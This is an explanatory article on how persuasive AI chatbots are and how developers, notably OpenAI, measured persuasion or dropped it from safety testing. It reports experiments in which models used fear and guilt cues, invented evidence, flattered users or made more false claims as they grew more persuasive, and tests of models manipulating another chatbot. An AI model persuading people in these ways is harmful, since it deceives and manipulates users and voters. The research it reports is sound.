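# Releasing chatbots to the public before their persuasive power is tested

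## What is a persuasion safeguard, and what would count as testing one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that converse with people in text or speech. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Business customers, such as a bank, a newspaper or a political campaign, can build their own services on the model. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before anyone had measured how well they change minds. Experiments have since found that a chatbot told to argue for a political position can noticeably shift opinions in a single conversation.

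A persuasion safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, limit, reveal or detect harmful persuasion by a chatbot. It may be training that teaches the model to refuse some requests, a clause in the terms of use, a program that scans conversations, a notice on the screen, or a decision about who gets access. People disagree about whether developers should have to measure how persuasive a new model is, and whether they should have to show that its safeguards work, before releasing it to the public. Progress on either question requires some agreement on what harmful persuasion is.

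### Reasons, manipulation and coercion

Persuading someone means changing what they believe, want or do by communicating with them. Persuasion is not wrong in itself. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that democratic elections and most of commerce depend on it.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, is the usual starting point for defining persuasion. It distinguishes persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information,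 in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line funded by a property tax rise, and a resident asks a chatbot how to vote. It recommends voting yes, gives the estimated cost per household and the likely saving in travel time, tells her where to find the council's study, and mentions that opponents doubt the passenger forecasts. She can check all of this and remain unconvinced. Suppose instead that the chatbot makes the same recommendation but tells her that nearly everyone on her street has decided to vote yes, that only a selfish person would deny nurses a way to get to work, and that she must make up her mind tonight. It has invented the claim about her neighbours and the deadline, and it mentions the nurses to make her feel guilty. Coercion would require some power over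 her, for example if the chatbot also handled her housing benefit and refused to file the claim until she pledged her vote. El-Sayed and colleagues set coercion aside as largely hypothetical for AI.

A reply is harder to classify when every sentence in it is true but the chatbot leaves out the tax rise. Jones and Bergen (2024) write in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that there may be no clear line between reasons and manipulation when facts are used selectively. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites health research and shames the client's body in the same session. Anyone who tests a chatbot for manipulation has to classify thousands of replies like these.

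Manipulation is also hard to define because the word ordinarily implies intent, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this. One is to look only at a model's outputs and their effects. The other is to define intent through behaviour, for instance by checking whether misleading replies appear when instructions or rewards favour them. The first approach has the advantage of covering persuasion that nobody planned, such as sycophancy. This is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which can strengthen a mistaken belief.

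El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulating the resident wrongs her even if she votes as she would have anyway. Honest persuasion can lead to harm too, as when good arguments convince a parent to serve a nutritious meal and the parent does not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. So a developer might test for manipulative replies or for harmful outcomes, and a chatbot could pass either test while failing the other.

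### Capability, propensity and exposure

Persuasive capability is how effectively a model can persuade people when it attempts to. Propensity is how often it attempts to, whether or not it is asked. Exposure is the share of users who encounter persuasive content when they use the chatbot. Public debate often confuses the three, usually by treating a result about capability as a forecast of how chatbots will affect the electorate.

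An example shows why that fails. If a persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and one user in a hundred ever has such a conversation, the average shift across all users is 0.1 points. A chatbot's propensity to persuade affects how many users are exposed, since one that never argues exposes nobody. But even an insistent chatbot needs a conversation where the subject can come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, secretly instructed a chatbot to raise universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed, and four in ten of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, judged that chatbots did not then offer much greater potential for mass political persuasion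 than existing methods, but that this could change if models improved or if it became easier to draw people into such conversations.

Harm through changed minds therefore requires all three, though on the account above, a failed attempt at manipulation is still a wrong in process. Averages can also mislead, because a tiny average shift may decide a close vote or hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

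A test of one quantity also cannot stand in for a test of another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal through its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. They also told one version to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one such cue, against 8.8% of the second's, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed policy opinions. Measuring only opinions would therefore have missed the difference in manipulation, while counting only cues would have suggested a difference in persuasion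 that the researchers did not find.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's behaviour depends on its propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. They note that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Across six families of models, they predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone, though they tested traits such as risk aversion, not manipulation. They also treat too little of a propensity as a possible problem. A chatbot that never urged anyone to do anything would be no use to a smoker who had asked for help quitting.

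### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and rate it again. A randomly chosen control group answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They measured the effect as a percentage-point shift, which is the difference between the two groups' average opinion afterwards.

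Here is a miniature version with ten invented people and the statement "the city should build the tram line".

| Group | Ratings before | Mean | Ratings after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | 15, 30, 45, 70, 80 | 48 | 25, 45, 55, 80, 90 | 59 |
| Control | 10, 35, 40, 75, 80 | 48 | 10, 40, 40, 80, 80 | 50 |

The chatbot group rose by 11 points. The control group rose by 2, perhaps because of something in the news, so the chatbot's effect is 59 − 50 = 9 points.

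To compare results from different scales, researchers need a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers vary. The control group's final ratings differ from their mean of 50 by −40, −10, −10, 30 and 30. The squares of these differences add up to 3,600. Dividing by four (one fewer than the number of people, a standard correction) gives 900, and the square root of that is the SD, 30. The effect is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3 SD.

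The nine-point effect is an average, so it can differ from the percentage of people who changed sides. In the table, three of the five people who talked to the chatbot end above 50, compared with two of the five controls, a gap of 20 percentage points in would-be votes. If the person who moved from 45 to 55 had stopped at 49, the average would have barely changed, but the gap in votes would have vanished. Real studies show the same divergence. Velez and colleagues report the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 SD, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points once they recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote. A reader who sees only the 21-point figure will get a different impression from one who sees only the 0.49-point figure. For the 100-point scale, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens a ten-point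 shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

Relative figures need the same care. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to pack in facts made it 27% more persuasive, an increase from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

The choice of control group matters as much as the unit. Akbulut and colleagues gave their controls cards that argued for one side, so their results show how much more a chatbot persuades than the cards do. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive chat with no persuasive chat, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Sample size matters too. A test on ten people is too small to be conclusive, since chance alone could easily produce a nine-point gap between groups of five.

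The method mostly measures opinion shortly after a chat. Wardle and colleagues (2026) criticize research on using language models to counter false beliefs for largely treating persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. Some teams follow up with participants weeks later, or offer them a petition to sign or a chance to donate money, but these remain supplementary measures.

### Having a safeguard and testing it

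A developer's ban on election deception in its terms of use is a safeguard, whether or not it works. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a procedure for testing whether safeguards work, devised for misuse such as cyber attacks. The developer first turns its rule into a requirement, so that "users may not do this" becomes "our safeguards must prevent users from doing this", and specifies which users it means. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests because people keep finding new ways round them, and decides whether all this is enough, preferably with outsiders checking the reasoning.

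What counts as evidence depends on the safeguard.

Developers use post-training, the further training that shapes how a base model behaves, to make it refuse certain requests. Testing this means making those requests, both plainly and in disguise, and counting how often the model complies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested models with 600 claims ranging from harmless facts to incitement. One model argued for the claim, another played a sceptical user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. They did not measure whether the attempt succeeded, partly because a message that fails with one reader may persuade another, and because trials on real people would be unethical for the worst topics. The harmless claims matter too, because a model can score perfectly on refusals by refusing everything.

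A developer can write a usage rule without enforcing it. To test enforcement, investigators could open accounts, use them to break the rule, and record how many accounts the developer catches and how long it takes.

**Monitoring.** Testing a monitor means running it on conversations that people have already labelled, then counting both the manipulation it misses and the innocent chats it flags. Akbulut and colleagues checked their automated judge on 499 replies, using 5,401 human annotations. They had validated it only on public policy, so they did not use it on their finance and health conversations, a restraint that is rare in claims about monitoring.

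One possible safeguard is a disclosure notice telling users that they are talking to an AI, or that the AI has instructions to favour one side. The proper test is to show the notice to a random half of users and check whether their opinions shift less than the other half's. Whether users noticed or liked the disclosure is a much weaker measure.

**Limits on access** include age checks, vetting of business customers, and withholding a model altogether. Testing them would mean checking whether the people shut out can get around the limits, or can find a similarly persuasive model elsewhere. The limits may achieve little if an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, persuades about as well.

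GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, and recommends that developers publish how often theirs block harmless requests. Persuasion safeguards look harder to judge because the danger is harder to define, since much persuasion is harmless and some of it is what the user wants.

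### Should release wait for measurement?

Supporters of testing before release start from scale and privacy. Rivals can read and answer a pamphlet, but nobody reviews most of what chatbots tell their users, which El-Sayed and colleagues give as one reason for a precautionary approach. A chatbot can also adjust its approach after each reply, over weeks if need be. If it manipulates people, the developer will find out only after it has happened to a great many of them. Supporters argue that testing is a small burden by comparison, and that only the developer can do it before release.

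The other side argues that we learn a chatbot's effects by releasing it. Ethics rules stop researchers from doing participants real harm, so trials before release have to use invented supplements and small bonuses, and it is unclear how far the results apply outside the trial. Exposure to persuasion also depends on what people choose to talk about. The other side also objects on principle that free societies do not normally license speech in advance, and that a government allowed to hold back a chatbot for being too convincing has power over argument itself. Delay also withholds a benefit if the same skill helps people stop smoking or give up a conspiracy theory.

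The objection of principle applies most strongly to a licence and less to a duty to measure and publish. A developer might also use a result to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for extra safeguards, without an official having to grant permission. A first estimate of exposure does not require a public launch, since Velez and colleagues made one on a private platform with 3,160 recruits. But they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered conversations towards economics, which probably made exposure higher than in ordinary use.

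## Was persuasion measured before chatbots reached the public?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without publishing any measurement of how well it could change people's minds. In March 2023, the company released its next major model, GPT-4, with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model and what it found. Outside experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI judged that it could rival human propagandists in many areas. This was an opinion about the model's writing, and OpenAI reported no experiment on readers.

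Academic researchers measured persuasion sooner than the companies did. In February 2023, Bai and colleagues posted *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues*, a set of experiments with short messages from GPT-3, an older model. Participants read a message but could not reply. Trials of live conversation followed in the spring of 2024. In March, nearly sixteen months after ChatGPT came out, Salvi and colleagues posted *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person.

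Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024, five weeks after customers began using Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. The researchers chose topics on which few people hold settled views, such as rules for space exploration. Opinions change more easily on such topics, so the results may not apply to abortion or immigration. Arguments from Claude 3 Opus and from human writers showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness. Newer generations of Claude were more persuasive than older ones, and the models were most persuasive when the researchers let them invent evidence.

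Chatbot use grew much faster than the evidence on how persuasive chatbots are. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, October 2025). OpenAI later reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, September 2026). Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Alphabet's figures (PPC Land, *Gemini app gained 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, October 2026). Adding the last two figures would not give the total number of users, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

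| Date | Releases and users | Measurement of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None published |
| February 2023 | | Bai and colleagues test GPT-3's messages |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Expert opinion only |
| December 2023 | ChatGPT has reached 100 million weekly users | OpenAI undertakes to rate persuasion before release |
| March–April 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus | Salvi and colleagues test debates; Anthropic tests written arguments |
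| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | OpenAI announces "not above Medium", without details |
| August 2024 | | OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's persuasion rating and tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework |
| July 2025 | | Hackenburg and colleagues post their British experiment |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT passes 800 million weekly users | |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI: 1.2 billion weekly; Gemini: 1 billion monthly | |

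### OpenAI's promise to test before release

In a statement for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, OpenAI said it intended to track persuasion alongside cyber attacks, weapons and models that copy themselves. It set out how in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December. The company would test each new model in four categories, of which persuasion was one, and give it one of four ratings in each. For persuasion the ratings were:

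- **Low:** the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches typical human work, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not define, and could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** it can "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that runs against "their natural interest".

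OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and that a model would make persuasion up to its own skill level nearly free to produce. A Medium model was therefore like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A Critical one would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

OpenAI would rate a model before and after adding safeguards, and would release it only if the second rating was Medium or lower in every category. It could not further develop a model still rated Critical after safeguards. OpenAI repeated the release rule in a safety update on 21 May 2024, when it reported having "more than a hundred million users". It also promised in the framework's governance section that independent third parties would audit the ratings.

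OpenAI's scale was hard to use for persuasion above Medium. Researchers can compare a chatbot with a newspaper column or a stranger, but they cannot recruit country-wide change agents as a comparison group. Testing for Critical would mean trying to make people act against their own interests, which no ethics board would allow in any serious form. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative at the time and expected to revise them.

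The second rating also had a weakness. If a developer trains a model to refuse political persuasion and then repeats the test, the score drops, even though a user who knows how to get round the refusal still has access to the full capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls this way of checking safeguards "totally inadequate" for that reason.

### How GPT-4o and its successors scored

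OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), stated that the model did not score above Medium in any category. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, gave the persuasion rating itself and described the tests. By then people had been using the model's text version for 87 days. The voice version was still in a limited trial, so the rating was published before most people could use that version.

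The testing took place just before the launch. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One person familiar with the matter said that "we basically failed at the process". A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed", and said that the company would have launched an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming had turned up. The complaints were about time. Booking human evaluators in several cities had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small expense for a product with this many users.

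OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion through text and Low for persuasion through voice. Persuasion was the only category above Low, so it set the model's overall rating. In the text test, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which put it marginally into the Medium range.

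To test voice persuasion, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured changes in which party they would hypothetically support. Talking to GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of talking to a person, and an AI audio clip had 78% of the effect of a human one. OpenAI did not publish the underlying changes, so readers cannot tell whether the effects were large or small. A week later, the company measured effects of 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips, both close to zero. Participants heard the opposing case in a debriefing after that second survey, so the debriefing cannot explain why the effect faded.

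None of this broke OpenAI's rule about release, which permitted a Medium rating. OpenAI had also promised independent audits. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, examined GPT-4o after the text version came out, but they looked at its ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers. OpenAI reported no outside check of the persuasion rating, and Stein-Perlman writes that the company ignored its promise.

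OpenAI later gave the same Medium rating for persuasion to o1 in December 2024, o3-mini in January 2025, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. By then the tests had changed, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists three of them. ChangeMyView, named after a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, compared the model's replies with human ones. MakeMePay measured how well the model could manipulate GPT-4o into donating money in a simulated game, and MakeMeSay measured how well it could trick GPT-4o into saying a particular word.

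In two of the three tests, the model tried to persuade another chatbot. Such tests are cheap and quick to repeat, and they cover deception and social engineering, which OpenAI had classed as persuasion from the start. But a model that is good at fooling GPT-4o may not be good at fooling people, and OpenAI gave no evidence in the card that the two abilities are linked.

OpenAI also argued in the card that deep research was too slow, expensive and wordy for a mass persuasion campaign. This offers some reassurance about deep research at the time, but less about its successors, because prices fall. In the same passage, the company said it was reconsidering its whole approach. The influence operations it had caught on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and its tests captured neither.

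### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Seven weeks later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. It also has a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that need more study before OpenAI can track them. Persuasion is on neither list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models for persuasion before releasing them. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

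To be tracked, a capability now has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
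4. **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that its framework covers risks meeting a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which of the criteria they fail to meet.

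Persuasion most clearly falls short on severity. A chatbot could swing a national election without killing anyone or harming the economy. Most people would call that a disaster, but the definition counts damage to democracy only if it leads to deaths or enormous losses. A chatbot could cause such harm by helping to incite ethnic violence or by running fraud on a vast scale, so persuasion probably passes the test of plausibility. But these cases involve longer chains of events than going from a weapon recipe to a weapon.

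It is doubtful that persuasion is measurable, given what OpenAI had said about its own tests in February, but that cannot fully explain its absence from the Research Categories. OpenAI created these categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously, and it included nuclear weapons while conceding that it could not fully study them without access to classified information. If measurement had been the only problem, persuasion would have belonged there too. Severity is a better explanation, because even a Research Category must have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm.

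Whether persuasion is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Demagogues won elections long before 2021, but they could not hold a tailored conversation with every voter for almost nothing. In 2023, OpenAI gave cost as its reason for tracking persuasion.

On the last criterion, OpenAI could cite its GPT-4o results, in which the effect had disappeared after a week. Opinions can change back, but the harm is often irremediable if someone acts during that week, for example by voting or sending money to a fraudster.

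On OpenAI's reading, persuasion fails the severity criterion, probably the fifth criterion, and arguably the measurability criterion. But the threshold for severity had hardly changed since 2023, when the company defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people, and listed persuasion under it. Either OpenAI came to think that persuasion could do less damage than it once feared, or it decided that persuasion never belonged on the list. It published no analysis supporting either view.

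### The dispute over the removal

OpenAI says it deals with persuasion by other means. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement, lists three: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and forbids using them to manipulate political views; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and mentions its work on C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

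The investigations are the strongest part of this. OpenAI learned from them that real operations depend on repeated exposure, which a single laboratory session will miss. C2PA is nearly irrelevant to chatbots, since it was designed for images and recordings, and a person in a conversation already knows, or could be told, where the words come from. The restrictions on campaigning apply to users, so they don't prevent persuasion that no user asked for. Later the same month OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much.

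A more basic problem is that OpenAI's list contains only safeguards, which don't replace the measurement the company removed. A company that bans campaigning still needs to know how much damage a breach would do to decide how much to spend on enforcement. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasive capabilities, but it dropped its commitment to do so before each release and to hold back any model that scored too high.

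An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the change by arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or hacking. Both are fair reasons not to tie the release rule to a number nobody trusts, but they don't justify ending measurement, which OpenAI had managed in a study with 3,800 people the year before.

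Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, made the fullest objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the first framework, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it. He accepts that society can handle much of the Medium level. But he argues that it could not handle a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and that a company has to watch for such a model long before it exists. The only technical ground he finds for excluding persuasion is the fifth criterion, and he thinks that ground fails too. People normally reverse a harm once they notice it, but people who have been persuaded may not want to. A model at the Critical level could presumably also persuade its testers that it was not.

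This account of OpenAI's reasoning leaves out severity, which fits the company's wording better. The point about reversal is still a good one, and it does not require superhuman powers, since members of ordinary cults resist rescue. But Mowshowitz lacks evidence that models were heading towards Critical, and in OpenAI's own voice test the model did worse than a human stranger. His case therefore rests on caution, and it is stronger when the precaution is less of a burden. Continuing to run a test and publish the result is a small burden, but blocking a release because of a threshold that nobody knows how to test could be a very large one.

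Stein-Perlman, who has tracked how AI companies keep their safety commitments, is otherwise harshly critical of the new framework, but he thinks that dropping persuasion "seems right". He is somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, which he thinks was OpenAI's focus. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues give this distinction some support, since manipulative cues and shifts in policy opinion did not rise together. But the old category also included deception and social engineering, and OpenAI dropped those tests too. A new Research Category called Undermining Safeguards covers deception only by a model trying to defeat the controls on it, so it excludes a chatbot that deceives a member of the public about a pension. Stein-Perlman's reasoning therefore supports dropping only the tests of whether models change people's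 views, and keeping those for manipulation and deception.

Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at the policy institute RAND Europe, was more guarded. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be reclassifying persuasion from a core risk to either a matter for society and regulators or a part of its ordinary rules on model development and use. He said it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, because AI's persuasive capabilities there were "still a contested issue". He described the change without judging it, and his description was accurate in April 2025. Three months later, the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues removed most of the doubt that chatbots can shift political opinions when told to, but it left open how often that happens outside experiments.

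Other critics suspected OpenAI's motives. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies deprioritised risks just as their systems were "inching up" on those risks. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion stayed at Medium from GPT-4o onwards, although the gap between Medium and High was so wide that the rating could have hidden a good deal of progress. The ratings for the other three categories, cyber attacks, biological threats and autonomy, rose from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for deep research, and OpenAI expected biological threats to reach High soon. It kept tracking cyber attacks and biological threats. Within autonomy, it kept tracking self-improvement and moved the rest to the Research Categories. Bogen's complaint about disclosure is better supported, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report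 in the same week as the new framework, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

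## How persuasive are chatbots when told to persuade?

In the spring of 2025, while OpenAI was dropping persuasion from its safety framework, Hackenburg and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and several universities were finishing the largest experiment on AI persuasion to date. They posted their results that July, and *Science* published them in December. Like most research on the subject, the experiment used chatbots instructed to argue for one side, so it measured how persuasive they can be.

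### Size, training and instructions

The team tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. On average, conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about three points more.

The researchers also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. In the table, "compute" means the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is a rough measure of its size.

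| Change | Shift before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

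Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. A developer can therefore change a model's persuasiveness considerably with an ordinary update, possibly without meaning to. A test of the August version would have underestimated how persuasive its successor was.

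Personalisation made the least difference, although much of the worry about AI persuasion has centred on it. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and gave others details such as age and party as well. No method of personalisation added more than a point. Among eight styles of argument, supplying facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques that political scientists have studied closely: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

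The method of choosing among replies affects who can build a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the other person. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. In the first version of their paper, they reported that this method raised the shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That equalled the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

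Kobi Hackenburg concluded in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can be as persuasive as massive commercial ones. This is true of the comparison he made, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was still well ahead, at 11.8 points. A much larger model was also picking the small model's replies. The researchers tried training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which would have produced a model that needed no such help, but they found no significant gain. So in 2025 a would-be propagandist with a laptop also needed a capable model to act as judge and thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings. A well-funded group could obtain both, and the researchers think a less restricted version of their method would work better.

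### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The models made 466,769 checkable claims in these conversations. An AI system with web search rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings closely matched professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one of the experiments were 56% and 70%. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. About 30% of its claims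 would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the experiments.

The evidence suggests that false claims did not make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasive power once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. If so, making chatbots more accurate would make their persuasion more honest without making it much weaker.

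### Voters in three elections

People are easier to persuade on policy questions such as rail fares than in a presidential election, where most have already chosen a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

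In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), Bailey and Torres describe a US study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and compared the answers of those who had heard opposite cases.

| Chatbot argued for | Gap in stated votes for that candidate (percentage points) |
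|---|---|
| Harris (United States) | 3.1 |
| Trump (United States) | 2.2 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

These gaps overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the rival. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation in his favour, while the equivalent rise for Harris in the United States was 2.1 points. Opinions of Harris and Trump were probably more settled, which would explain the smaller American effects.

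The American chatbots also made people who already backed the chatbot's candidate slightly more likely to say they would vote. Their stated likelihood of voting rose by between two and three points, and it rose most among those who had not been certain to vote. This effect is easy to overlook in a study that measures only changes of mind.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to a press release carried by Nature Asia (2025). This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

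### Contests with people

A shift of nine points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run for the AI Security Institute, that compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each person typed messages to either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy proposals, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

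The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary panel members competed for a top prize of £1,000.

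| Human persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
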